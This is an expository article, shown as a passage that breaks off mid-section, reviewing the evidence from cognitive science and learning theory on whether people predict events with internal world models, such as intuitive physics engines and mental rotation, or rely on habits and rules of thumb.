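# Cognitive maps, mental simulation and intuitive physics: the evidence that people think with a model of the world

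## What an internal model is and how one would detect it

In cognitive science, an internal model, or world model, is a person's or animal's representation of what states the world can be in and how one state leads to another. Many researchers think people use such models to work out what would happen before they act. Others think habits and rules of thumb explain most of what people do, and some take the middle view that people build a small model for the task at hand and then discard it. The dispute covers rats in mazes, planning in games, mental images, and guesses about whether a pile of blocks will fall. AI researchers follow it too, because many of them want to build machines with world models.

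A person carrying a full cup of tea through a cluttered kitchen steps around the open dishwasher, slows before the corner and reaches the table without spilling. Someone watching could not tell whether the carrier foresaw how the tea would slosh or relied, without foresight, on habits formed over years of carrying cups.

### Craik's small-scale model

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) put forward the modern form of the idea as a hypothesis about what thought does. If an organism has in its head a "'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions", he argued, it can "try out various alternatives", choose the best and "react to future situations before they arise". His favourite example was the engineer who can work out in advance whether a bridge will bear a train, and so does not have to build one bridge after another and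 test each with a train.

Craik split prediction into three steps. Translation turns an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols. Inference derives new symbols from these. Retranslation turns the new symbols back into something in the world, as when builders follow a design, or at least lets the thinker recognise that an event matches the prediction. He suggested that in a nervous system the sense organs translate by setting up patterns of neural activity, which excite other patterns, and the last of these drive the muscles. In the kitchen, the sight of the dishwasher door and the brimming cup would set up one pattern, which would lead to another standing for tea on the floor, and the legs would take the longer way round.

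For Craik, a model shares the "relation-structure" of the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time. It need not look like the original. Kelvin's tide predictor, made of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it adds oscillations of different frequencies to give the height of the tide. A model is useful because it is cheaper, quicker or handier than the real thing, which is why the designers of the liner Queen Mary used a small hull in a tank.

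Craik also accepted that any model must break down somewhere, because it differs from what it imitates. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a person who mispredicts where the tea will go may have no model of liquids, or may have one that leaves something out. Craik was cautious in his claims. He called the anatomical and electrical evidence "scanty", and he allowed that a mind might also work in other ways.

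### States, transitions and steps

To make the proposal testable, researchers have had to specify what the model contains. A state describes everything about a situation that affects what happens next. For the tea carrier, it includes the carrier's position and walking speed, the tilt of the cup, the level of the tea and the position of the dishwasher door, but not the colour of the cupboards. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, s', given the present state, s, and the action taken, a. It is usually written P(s'|s,a). If the tea is just below the rim and the carrier turns sharply, the function might assign a probability of 0.7 to a spill. The state can also change without any action, as when tea keeps sloshing after the carrier stops.

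A world model contains some version of the transition function, possibly a rough one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, count any approximation whose errors stay within a fixed bound. They distinguish this from a looser usage that requires only a representation of the present state. By their standard, knowing that hitting the dishwasher door with a shin will throw the tea forward is part of a world model, but knowing only where the door is does not count as one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that AI researchers have no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

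Mental simulation means advancing a world model step by step, where each intermediate step stands for a state the world could pass through. *Chain-of-Time* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) formalises this in a way close to Craik's. One function turns an image of the scene into a state, which specifies the objects, their positions and their physical properties. A second takes that state and returns a spread of possible states a moment later, and the simulator applies it repeatedly, each time to the previous result. A third can turn the final state back into an image, but it is optional, so a person could in principle simulate the slosh of the tea without picturing it. Every function adds some noise, so a wrong prediction can come from misreading the scene or from predicting badly how it will change. The proposal that people run something like a physics engine, the program that computes approximate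 motion in a video game, is about the second function.

Many computations go step by step without simulating anything. Suppose a table of coordinates records a saucepan on a counter, seen from above, with its centre at (0, 0), the end of its handle at (30, 0) and its pouring lip at (0, 10). Swapping the two columns of the table and then reversing the sign of the first turns the pan a quarter-circle anticlockwise, which puts the handle at (0, 30) and the lip at (−10, 0). After the swap but before the change of sign, the handle is at (0, 30) and the lip is at (10, 0). This is the pan's mirror image, which a real pan never passes through as it turns. A real pan does pass through an eighth of a turn, with the handle near (21, 21), but the table never holds those numbers. The procedure gives the correct end state even though its intermediate step depicts no stage of the turn, so anyone who checked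 only the final answer could not tell it from a simulation.

A heuristic is a simple rule that goes straight from a visible feature to a judgment, such as "a cup that full will spill", without representing states or transitions. The rule is quick and mostly right, but it gives the wrong answer when the cup has a lid.

### Choosing with a model and without one

Planning is choosing actions by working out where they would lead and comparing the results. Researchers who study learning from reward call this model-based choice. Model-free choice instead relies on cached values, which are stored estimates of how good each action has proved, without any record of what the action leads to.

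Suppose the tea carrier always goes left round the kitchen table. A model-free carrier does this because going left has turned out well before, while a model-based carrier does it because they expect the floor there to be clear and their socks to stay dry. If someone then calls from the next room that the floor on the left is wet, the model-based carrier goes right at once. The model-free carrier still goes left, slips, and may need several bad trips before the stored value of "left" drops below that of "right".

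In *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, Daw describes this kind of planning as a search through a cognitive map, the stored knowledge of places and their relations that the psychologist Edward Tolman believed rats have. Daw finds it surprising that one of the most successful theories of how the brain chooses actions, based on the firing of dopamine neurons, involves no search. In that theory, animals learn whole sequences of actions by reinforcement.

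Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) explain in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that model-based choice is slow and takes a lot of computation, but uses information efficiently, because a single discovery can immediately change the value of every action that depends on it. Model-free choice is fast but uses information inefficiently, because it keeps only how good an outcome was and discards what happened. In most laboratory tasks the two produce similar behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers have relied mainly on three kinds of evidence.

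### Success in situations never met before

If the carrier does just as well in a stranger's kitchen or on a boat, habit looks like a poor explanation, because nobody can have a cached value for an action they have never tried in a place they have never seen. But new situations resemble old ones. A rule such as "hold it level and go slowly" works in almost any kitchen, and someone who follows it will look as if they had foreseen a good deal. Success is therefore stronger evidence of an internal model when the new tasks are varied and demanding.

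Richens and colleagues proved a theorem that makes this dependence exact, at least for idealised agents. Their agent lives in a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, sees the whole state, and can get from any state to any other. Someone hands it goals, each of them a chain of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such chains. The agent does not have to be perfect. On every goal its chance of success must reach at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best chance possible. Then the agent's choices alone fix an estimate of each transition probability P, written P̂, with an error of at most

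$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works like finding out how likely someone thinks rain is by offering them bets. When the agent must choose between two goals that cannot both be achieved, its first move shows which has the better chance. With enough such choices, one can estimate the probability closely.

The error bound depends strongly on n, the number of sub-goals in a chain. For a transition with an even chance of happening and an agent that reaches 90 per cent of the best possible success rate, the bound is about 0.75 with chains of two sub-goals. That is uninformative, because an estimate of an even chance can never be off by more than 0.5. The bound falls to about 0.11 with chains of 51 sub-goals and to about 0.03 with chains of 501. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can extract any such model from the choices of agents that care only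 about the immediate result of their next action.

So broad success on long tasks must rest on rules that carry some information about how the world changes. The theorem does not show that people simulate, because the model may exist only in the pattern of the agent's choices, and the agent may never use it to simulate events step by step. Testing twenty volunteers on a few unfamiliar problems is also far from meeting the theorem's conditions.

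### Adjusting when one thing changes

The wet floor example suggests a sharper test, which is to change a single fact and see whether the right behaviour changes immediately. Experimenters have long done this with animals, using a method called outcome devaluation. In Akam and colleagues' description, an animal learns to press two levers that deliver pellets of different flavours. The experimenters then make one flavour repellent by pairing it with illness, away from the levers. When the animal gets the levers back, neither delivers anything, so it can learn nothing new by pressing. An animal that knows which lever leads to which pellet should avoid the lever for the spoiled flavour. One with only cached values should press both as before, because a habit needs fresh experience of reward before it can change, as *Devaluation and sequential decisions* also stresses. The second lever is included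 to rule out a general loss of appetite.

Animals usually pass this test early in training. After long training under suitable conditions, they can start to fail it and keep pressing the lever for food they no longer want. The same animal can evidently be model-based on a task one month and look model-free on it the next, so a single result is weak evidence of whether the animal is model-based in general.

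Passing a test for an internal model can also mislead. The two-step task, popular in studies of people, repeats the single-change test over many trials. The player picks A or B. A usually leads to one place and B to another, but on 30 per cent of trials they swap. Each place then gives a reward with a probability that drifts over time. Suppose the player picks A, lands by a rare swap in the place B usually leads to, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner picks A again, whereas a model-based player switches to B, which usually leads to the place that just gave the reward.

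Akam and colleagues simulated learners that never plan and found that some still make the clever switch. One of them treats the last trial as a cue. It learns separate values for A and B after each combination of place and payout, which gives it fixed rules such as "after a win in B's place, choose B". Standard analyses would classify it as model-based. Akam and colleagues also tested this learner on a simplified version of the task in which planning helps. In that version, a model-based player won on 65 per cent of trials and a simple model-free one on 59 per cent. In the original, both won on about 56 per cent, so planning gave no advantage. A test that uses a one-off change, such as devaluation, is less prone to this problem because the animal has had no run of earlier trials on which to learn a rule for the change.

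### Traces of the steps in between

Neither kind of test addresses the saucepan problem, where the end state is right but it is unclear how it was reached. So researchers look for signs of the intermediate states in response times, eye movements or the firing of neurons.

Cooper (1976), in *Demonstration of a mental analog of an external rotation*, gives an example of such a sign. Six practised volunteers saw an angular shape, then imagined it turning clockwise in a blank circle at a comfortable pace. Cooper knew from an earlier experiment how fast each volunteer turned each shape, and used these speeds to time the appearance of a test shape. The volunteer had to decide whether the test shape was the original or its mirror image. When it appeared at the angle the imagined shape should have reached by then, volunteers answered about equally quickly however far the shape had turned, with average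 times for the various angles within 32 milliseconds of one another. When it appeared at another angle, answers took about 1.6 milliseconds longer for every degree of mismatch.

Cooper also tested the volunteers at angles at which they had never seen the shapes, halfway between the 60-degree steps used in earlier training. They answered just as fast at these angles. If they had been recalling stored views one after another, they should have been slower at the unfamiliar angles. If they had learned to spot some feature that looks the same at any angle, a mismatch should not have slowed them down.

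Cooper claimed only that at each stage of the imagined turn, the person is readiest for the object at the corresponding angle. This does not require a picture that turns inside the head, and Cooper left open whether the process runs smoothly or in jumps of up to 30 degrees. *A theoretical perspective on action consequences in action imagery* describes a rival view, held by the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, that imagery draws on abstract knowledge and the experience of imagining is a by-product. Cooper's volunteers were told to imagine a turn, and people know that a turning object passes through the angles in between. They might have used that knowledge to get ready for each angle at about the right time, with nothing rotating in the mind. The wider timing evidence is also less regular than Cooper's. According to *The effect of internal and external visualization of rotation on postural stability*,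 response times in mental rotation studies always rise with angle but not always in a straight line, and people trading accuracy for speed may explain part of the rise. Not everyone solves such problems by mental rotation.

A different worry is that a real trace of simulation may appear only after the reasoning is done. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015) discusses an experiment in which people read that a carpenter turned a screw, and then that the boards had been connected too tightly. These readers found it easier to turn a hand anticlockwise, the direction that loosens a screw, while those who read that the boards were too loose found clockwise easier. Both groups seem to have simulated the carpenter's movement. But to know which way to simulate, a reader must first have worked out what the carpenter wanted and which direction would achieve it, so the simulation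 is a result of the physical reasoning rather than the means of doing it.

Eye movements and neural activity are open to the same doubt. Someone carrying tea who looks ahead to the table may be following an imagined walk, or just checking the floor for toys. Cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, may fire in a sequence that matches a path because the rat is considering that path, or because its brain is storing a walk it has already taken. Eye movements or neural activity are stronger evidence of an internal model when they precede a choice and predict it, including when the choice is a mistake. The evidence is stronger still when disrupting them changes what the animal or person does next.

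## The view that people simulate the world

The most developed version of Craik's hypothesis concerns everyday objects. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", a mental counterpart of the physics engines in video games. On this view, someone who glances at a stack of dirty plates and feels that it is about to fall has already simulated the collapse a few times in their head.

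Much earlier research had focused on people's mistakes about motion. Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2017), in *Mind Games*, started by observing instead that "what is most striking is how right we are", even about objects we have never encountered before. Exact calculation cannot explain this success. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, point out that no formula gives the outcome when even three objects collide, yet people stack dishes and pour drinks without trouble. People must have some way of getting a good enough answer with little computation, and game programmers have had to find one too.

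### From a glance to a judgment

A person first turns the scene into objects. Each object has a shape, a position and a speed, as well as properties that can't be seen directly, such as mass and friction. Battaglia and colleagues gave their engine the true layout of each scene and then added noise to it, without trying to explain how vision identifies the objects and their properties.

The blurring represents the viewer's uncertainty about the scene. Nobody can judge every block's position to the millimetre, so the model shifts each block at random by a small typical distance, σ. It can also add slight pushes, such as those from a draught or a knock on the table, and vary the blocks' weights. Each random draw gives one version of the scene that the viewer could not rule out.

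The engine then runs each version forward. It applies simple rules of motion over a very short interval, takes the result as its new starting point, and repeats. The engine in an earlier paper, *Internal physics models guide probabilistic judgments about object dynamics* (Hamrick, Battaglia and Tenenbaum, 2011), did this 1,500 times for each simulated second. Shorter steps make the result more accurate. According to the exact formula, a block that drops off a shelf falls 44 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. A simple program that updates the speed and then the position every tenth of a second gives 59 centimetres. Updating every hundredth of a second gives 46 centimetres but takes ten times as much computation. Battaglia and colleagues expect brains to tolerate such errors, because everyday predictions have to be quick and need not be as exact as an engineer's.

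Such an engine is a transition function for physical scenes, which Smith and colleagues write as Φ. In the 2013 model, all the uncertainty about the outcome came from the blurring and the random pushes, and the rules of motion were deterministic. Later work with a ball bouncing behind a screen suggests that people's uncertainty also grows as the ball moves, especially at collisions.

Finally, the person pools the runs into a judgment. Hamrick and colleagues give the formula, here with Φ for the engine:

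$$\bar{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\left(S_0^{(i)},\ \Phi(S_0^{(i)}, T)\right)$$

S₀⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th noisy version of the scene, T is how long the engine runs (two seconds of simulated time in the experiments), and N is the number of runs. The function f computes the answer to the question for each run from the state of the scene at the start and end.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person mentally runs ten noisy versions of a ten-block tower and it falls in seven of them. If f is 1 when the tower falls and 0 when it stands, the estimate is 0.7, and the person says that the tower will probably fall. Battaglia and colleagues used a finer measure, the share of blocks that fall, so a tower that loses one block counts as steadier than one that comes down completely. If the seven collapses brought down 9, 8, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 1 blocks, then 40 blocks out of 100 fell, and the estimate is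 0.4.

People may not need as many as ten runs. A single run of this tower would give the answer "it falls" 70 per cent of the time, the majority of five runs 84 per cent, and the majority of seven 87 per cent, so extra runs soon bring little benefit. Battaglia and colleagues estimated that their volunteers used about three to seven runs, because a person's answers varied about as much as the model's did with that many. The estimate is rough, because lapses of attention also make answers vary and would make the number of runs look smaller than it was.

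### The block-tower experiments

In the basic experiment, 13 people saw 60 virtual towers, each made of ten blocks stacked at random. They saw each tower six times and rated whether it would fall on a scale from 1 to 7. After each rating, they watched what happened to the tower under gravity. They were right 66 per cent of the time. The noisy engine's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with their average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlation was only 0.64 for an engine without noise, which always gives the true outcome for these towers.

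The noisy engine matched people's judgments partly because it made the same mistakes. One tower in the set stood, but was balanced so delicately that nearly every slightly shifted version of it collapsed. The engine predicted that it would almost certainly fall, and people judged it one of the least stable towers.

The volunteers do not seem to have learned the right answers from watching the towers fall. Their ratings did not improve over the six rounds, and ten other people who never saw the outcomes gave almost the same ratings, with a correlation of 0.95 between the groups.

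Battaglia and colleagues then asked ten people which way each tower would fall, and they answered by turning a line on the screen. With the same noise settings as before, the engine's average direction came within 45 degrees of theirs for 89 per cent of the towers. A random guess would come that close a quarter of the time. The correlation between the engine's directions and people's was 0.80, compared with 0.61 for the engine without noise.

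In two more experiments, some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, and their colour showed which. Each arrangement appeared twice, with the heavy blocks in different places, so a rule based on shape alone would give the same answer both times. People's answers changed, and the changes correlated with those in the engine's predictions at 0.73 for whether a tower would fall and 0.50 for the direction. Across all the towers, the engine's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.80 for falling and 0.78 for direction, compared with 0.63 and 0.41 for a version that ignored weight.

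In the last and most varied experiment, ten people imagined someone knocking a table hard enough to send blocks to the floor, and rated whether red or yellow blocks were more likely to go over the edge. The 60 scenes combined 12 arrangements of blocks with five tables, four of which had obstacles that could hold blocks back. On some trials an arrow showed where the knock would come from. The engine's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.89 without the arrow and 0.86 with it. When the simulation left out the obstacles, these correlations fell to 0.68 and 0.64. Leaving out the arrow's direction lowered the correlation only from 0.86 to 0.82, which could be due to chance, so the evidence that people took account of the obstacles is stronger than the evidence that they used the arrow.

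Battaglia and colleagues chose the amount of noise to fit the first experiment and kept it for the next three, adding only a setting for the weights. For the experiment with the knocked table, they kept the blur but replaced the light pushes with harder ones. The later fits are therefore hard to attribute to tuning.

### Comparing the engine with simple rules

People might instead use a rule such as "tall towers fall". Hamrick and colleagues found that height alone predicted people's ratings with a correlation of 0.77, against 0.89 for the engine. Squaring these correlations shows that height accounts for about 59 per cent of the variation between towers and the engine for about 79 per cent, so the engine did clearly but not overwhelmingly better. Other rules did much worse, with correlations of 0.43 for how top-heavy a tower was and 0.22 for how far its weight lay off centre.

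Height still helped to predict the ratings after Hamrick and colleagues had controlled for the engine's predictions. To remove the effect of height, they showed nine people 108 towers that were all 1.6 metres tall, and the engine's predictions still correlated with the ratings at 0.76. The correlation was 0.73 without noise, so this result supports the model's physics but provides little evidence about the noise. For the direction of fall, the correlation was 0.66 for the engine and only 0.18 for the direction in which the tower's weight lay off centre.

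Battaglia and colleagues also tried to predict people's answers from combinations of features, such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks. These predictions were always less accurate than the engine's, sometimes far less. But in the 2011 work, one group's ratings predicted another group's better than the engine predicted either, and Hamrick and colleagues conclude that people's judgments have some structure that their model lacks.

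All of this evidence concerns final answers, so it cannot rule out a shortcut like the one that turned the saucepan on paper.

### The argument from generality

Supporters of this view put more weight on the range of questions that one engine can answer than on any single correlation. Someone who has mentally simulated a collapse a few times can tell whether the tower falls, which way it goes, how far the blocks scatter and which one falls first. Someone who relies on rules needs a separate rule for each question, more rules for heavy blocks, obstacles and knocks, and some way of choosing among them. In the 2013 experiments, Battaglia and colleagues had to tailor the combination of features to each task, while the engine stayed much the same. "We know of no other approach that is a plausible competitor", they wrote, and they put their data online for anyone who wanted to try to develop one.

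People can also use the same engine to infer an object's properties from what happens to it. *Inferring Mass In Complex Scenes* (2016) gives the example of a forklift that is about to tip over as it lifts a container. An onlooker concludes that the container is heavier than the forklift, because otherwise the forklift would probably stay upright. If the onlooker initially thinks the container is equally likely to be heavy or light, and the forklift tips in eight out of ten imagined runs with a heavy container and two out of ten with a light one (again invented numbers), then seeing it tip makes "heavy" 80 per cent likely. In Smith and colleagues' account, people judge causes in a similar way. To decide whether one billiard ball caused another to go into the pocket, they rerun the scene without the first ball. To plan, they simulate different actions and pick the one with the best result.

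Memory is a more serious alternative to simulation than fixed rules are, since a person could recall similar scenes and predict the same outcome. Smith and colleagues report that a weighted average of only 50 remembered collisions was enough to match people's judgments of which of two colliding objects was heavier. Judgments about block towers are much harder to explain by memory. If each of ten blocks could sit in just ten places, there would be ten billion arrangements, and people give sensible answers about arrangements they have never seen.

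The argument works well against the view that people rely on many separate rules. It is weaker support for simulation, because a person could know how the world changes without running events forward in their mind. Richens and colleagues' theorem has the same gap.

### Shortcuts from video games

Ullman and colleagues made the proposal more specific by asking which shortcuts a mental engine would take. Simulating a game of billiards molecule by molecule would be accurate but far too slow. Another approach would be to treat the whole scene as a long list of numbers and learn how they tend to change. Game engines do something in between. They divide the scene into a few objects, let each move freely until two overlap, and then apply special rules for the collision. They also take shortcuts that have no basis in physics, and Ullman and colleagues think the mind may take some of the same ones.

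Game engines, for example, never calculate forces on walls and floors, because these are not supposed to move. People also seem to assume that walls and floors stay still. When experimenters move the walls of a small room, adults and children inside sway or lose their balance, as if they themselves were falling.

Engines also leave resting objects "asleep" until something hits them. When a rolling ball strikes a still one, the engine has to wake only the still ball. In Newton's physics the two balls exert equal forces on each other, but people see the rolling ball as the cause and the still ball as the thing affected.

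Another shortcut is to keep two versions of each object, a detailed shape for display and a crude body, often just a box, for working out collisions. This could explain a finding about babies. A toy duck goes behind a screen and a toy truck comes out the other side. When the screen drops to show only one toy, one-year-olds are surprised but younger babies are not, although ten-month-olds can easily tell a duck from a truck when both are in view. Ullman and colleagues suggest that the younger babies track only the crude bodies, which are similar. If so, children should notice when something solid becomes runny. Young children whose memory was under load noticed when a toy duck turned into goo, but not when a toy car turned into a shoe of similar shape.

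Most of these findings were known before the proposal, so they support it less strongly than predictions made in advance would. Game engines use many shortcuts, and Ullman and colleagues do not claim that the mind uses all of them, so a theorist can explain many results by choosing a shortcut that fits after the results are known.

### From blocks to liquids

Liquids are a harder case, because a splash of tea does not divide into a few solid objects. Bates, Yildirim and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation*, treated a liquid as a small crowd of particles. At each step, their program works out how dense the crowd is around each particle:

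$$\rho_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} m\, W(r_{ij}, h)$$

Here ρᵢ is the density at particle i, m is the mass of a particle, and r is the distance between two particles. The weight W shrinks with distance and is zero beyond h. Density determines pressure, and pressure and friction between the particles determine how each one moves next. More friction makes the liquid thicker. Commercial games use thousands of particles, but a simulation with about 50 matched people's predictions well. The match improved when Bates and colleagues slowed the simulated liquid, as if people imagined it falling more slowly than it does.

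In the first experiment, 65 people looked at still pictures of liquid above an obstacle course and estimated how much would end up in each of two basins. One group judged water and the other honey, across 120 scenes. In the second, 21 people estimated how much of each liquid would land in a cup in 60 scenes. Bates and colleagues chose these scenes because water and honey should end up in different places.

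They compared the particle engine with four rivals. One replaced the liquid with marbles. Another used rules in place of physics, so that each particle ran down the surface of an obstacle and shot a little way past the edge before dropping. A simpler "downhill" rule left out the overshoot. The last was a neural network, which learned from thousands of pictures to go straight from a scene to its outcome. Their correlations with people's average answers were:

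| Model | Water, basins | Honey, basins | Water, cup | Honey, cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle engine, with honey as slowed-down water | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Marbles | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Rules with overshoot | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Downhill rule | 0.58 | 0.73 | −0.22 | 0.79 |
| Neural network | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

No rival model matched the engine in every condition. The marbles model did as well for water in the cup but poorly for honey. The downhill rule did nearly as well as the engine for honey in the cup but worse than chance for water. Someone who predicted only honey could therefore have used a very simple rule, so the case for the engine again depends on its explaining people's answers across all the conditions. For water in the cup, the neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true outcomes but only 0.46 with people's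 answers, so it was good at the task but a poor model of how people do it.

The engine's own score of 0.57 for water in the cup is modest. People agreed with one another less on these scenes, and a minority gave answers unrelated to what the water would do. Bates and colleagues think the scenes were simply harder, because small changes in the simulation altered the outcome more.

### What the view commits its holders to

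If people predict events by simulating them, they have to pass through the states in between. Predicting a longer chain of events should take more time or effort, and the intermediate states should leave some trace. Unseen properties such as weight should alter predictions even when the layout stays the same, and people should be able to use what they learn about an object's weight in one task when they do the next.

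The view also predicts that people's mistakes come from imprecise perception, too few simulations or an identifiable shortcut. Answers that no such simulation could produce would count against the view, especially in familiar, realistic scenes.

Some researchers go further and hold that the engine is a separate mental faculty. If so, skill at predicting physical events should be partly independent of other skills. In *When it all falls down*, Mitko and Fischer (2020) asked 100 people online to predict which side of a platform most of a tower's blocks would land on, and also tested their mental rotation, paper folding and memory. People with better spatial skills tended to do better on the towers, but spatial skill and memory did not explain all the reliable differences between people. Mitko and Fischer suggest that people may have special resources for physics. The result fits a mental engine,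 but practice at recognising unstable shapes could also explain it.

No proponent of this view claims that people simulate everything. Ullman and colleagues accept that people find wheels and other spinning objects hard to simulate, and that people can solve some problems by quick reasoning without numbers. Battaglia and colleagues found signs that people fall back on rules when a simulation would take too much time and precision. These concessions are sensible, but they make the view harder to test. Unless proponents say beforehand when people simulate and when they use a rule, they can explain away any failed prediction by saying that people used a rule. Smith and colleagues call it an open question how people choose between the two.

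## The view that habits and rules of thumb are enough

Other researchers think people get by on habits and rules of thumb nearly all the time, and that a world model explains little of what they do. Learning theorists attribute skilled action to habits learned through reward. Psychologists who study judgment have found that people often base their judgments on a single visible cue. Some perception and robotics researchers argue that an animal seldom needs an internal model of the world, because it can look at the world itself. Despite their disagreements, these groups all prefer the simpler explanation when it fits the behaviour equally well.

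### Learning from reward alone

Clark Hull, whose theory of learning was among the most influential of the 1940s, held that animals learn connections between situations and responses. When a response leads to food, its connection to the situation grows stronger, and each further reward closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to full strength. In Hull's theory, a rat that has learned a maze turns left at the first junction because turning left there has led to food, and it does not know where the turn leads. His rival Tolman believed that the rat does know.

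Since the food comes only at the end of the maze, a theory like this has to explain how the early turns gain any strength. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, explains it by tying the value of each action to the value of the next one:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Q(s,a) is the cached value of action a in situation s, and r is the immediate reward. Q(s',a') is the cached value of the animal's next action, a', in its new situation, s'. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the value, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than expected. Dopamine neurons signal this error, according to the theory that Daw found surprising because it involves no search.

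Suppose a rat has to turn left at one junction and right at the next to reach food worth 1. Let α be 0.5, γ be 0.9 and the starting value of both turns be 0. On the first run, the left turn brings no food and leads to an action whose value is still 0, so its own value stays at 0. The right turn brings the food, and its value rises to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. On the second run, the left turn leads to an action worth 0.5, so its value rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225, and the value of the right turn rises to 0.75. After the third run the values are 0.45 and 0.875, so the rat now has a reason to turn left at the start.

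If the experimenter now removes the food, the rat turns left as usual and reaches a junction where the right turn is still worth 0.875. The value of turning left therefore rises from 0.45 to about 0.62 on the first run without food. The value of the right turn then falls to about 0.44, and the left turn starts to lose value only on the second run. This slow adjustment fits overtrained animals, which keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want, but not the same animals earlier in training, which adjust at once.

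Such a simple rule can produce impressive behaviour. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind reported that a program using a closely related rule had learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, without a model of any of them. On 29 of the games it reached more than three-quarters of a professional tester's score. But the program had practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, and the tester for about two hours, so the result is better evidence of what habits can achieve than of how people learn.

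### Judging by a single cue

Habits take practice, but a rule of thumb can guide judgments even about an event a person has never seen. In *Understanding Collision Dynamics*, Gilden and Proffitt (1989) studied the rules people use for collisions. They showed students an animation of a ball hitting a stationary ball of the same size and asked which was heavier.

What happens after the impact is enough to settle the question. Neither ball was drifting sideways beforehand, so their sideways momenta must cancel out afterwards, which means that

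$$\frac{m_1}{m_2} = \frac{v_2 \sin a_2}{v_1 \sin a_1}$$

Here m₁ is the mass of the incoming ball, v₁ its speed after the collision and a₁ the angle between its new path and its old one. The symbols m₂, v₂ and a₂ are the same quantities for the struck ball, whose angle is also measured from the incoming ball's old path. The ball that moves away from that line faster is therefore the lighter one.

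To use this fact, a viewer has to combine speed with angle, and Gilden and Proffitt argued that people do not combine them. They proposed that people use two separate rules: the ball that leaves faster is lighter, and the ball that turns through the larger angle is lighter, especially if it bounces back. When the rules disagree, people go by whichever cue is more striking.

In one of their collisions, the incoming ball had 60 per cent of the struck ball's mass. It arrived at a speed of 10 units and bounced back at 118 degrees and a speed of 3.5, while the struck ball left at 15 degrees and a speed of 7.2. The angle rule correctly implies that the incoming ball is lighter, but the speed rule implies that it is heavier. After the collision, the incoming ball's sideways speed is about 3.1 and the struck ball's is about 1.9, and dividing the second by the first gives the true mass ratio of 0.6.

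In their first experiment, with 24 students, the struck ball nearly always left faster, whichever ball was heavier. The speed rule therefore gave the right answer when the incoming ball was heavier and usually the wrong one when the struck ball was heavier. Students were right 87 per cent of the time in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. When a screen hid the incoming ball until the moment of impact, they were right 94 and 42 per cent of the time. Gilden and Proffitt think the screen made the bounce less noticeable, so students relied on speed alone. The formula uses nothing from before the impact, so anyone who followed it would have done as well with the screen as without it.

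In a second experiment, 12 students were right 83 per cent of the time when only one cue was striking, and 62 per cent when both were striking and pointed to different balls. In the conflicting cases they disagreed about which ball was heavier, but never rated the two as equal. Most students also stuck to their choice. Each student saw each of the three conflicting collisions four times, giving 36 sets of four answers. All four answers agreed in 22 of these sets, compared with the four or five expected from random guessing.

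These experiments tested a theory that people see relative mass directly, more than twenty years before the mental engine was proposed. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), who are among the main critics of that proposal, concede in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* that an engine with noisy perception can also produce errors about colliding objects. But the steady disagreement between individuals is harder to explain by noise, which should make each person's judgments vary. In *Heuristic judgment of mass ratio in two-body collisions*, Gilden and Proffitt (1994) went through another team's data point by point and found people using the same two rules.

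### Looking instead of predicting

The American psychologist James Gibson argued that perception relies much less on inference than most theories suppose. As an animal moves, the pattern of light reaching its eyes changes in ways that depend on the layout of its surroundings, and the animal can use these changes directly to guide its movements. The standard example is a baseball outfielder running to catch a high ball.

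One explanation is that the fielder notes the ball's initial speed and direction, simulates its flight, runs to the landing place and waits. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes this as the initial hypothesis about the problem. McLeod and Dienes (1996) start instead from an analysis that Chapman published in 1968 of what the fielder can see. Suppose the ball is coming straight at the fielder with horizontal speed v, and ignore air resistance and the fielder's height. If the flight lasts T seconds, the ball's height after t seconds is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it is going to land exactly where the fielder stands, it still has a distance of v(T − t) to cover. Dividing height by distance gives the tangent of α, the angle at which the fielder looks up:

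$$\tan \alpha = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,g\,t\,(T-t)}{v\,(T-t)} = \frac{g\,t}{2v}$$

The tangent therefore grows at a steady rate, but only for a fielder in the right place. For a ball that stays up for four seconds and travels 80 metres, it changes as follows:

| Fielder's position | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres too far forward | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.47 |
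| At the landing place | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 10 metres too far back | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

So the fielder should back up if the tangent's growth is speeding up, and come forward if it is slowing down. A fielder who runs so that the tangent keeps growing at a steady rate will meet the ball without having worked out where it would land.

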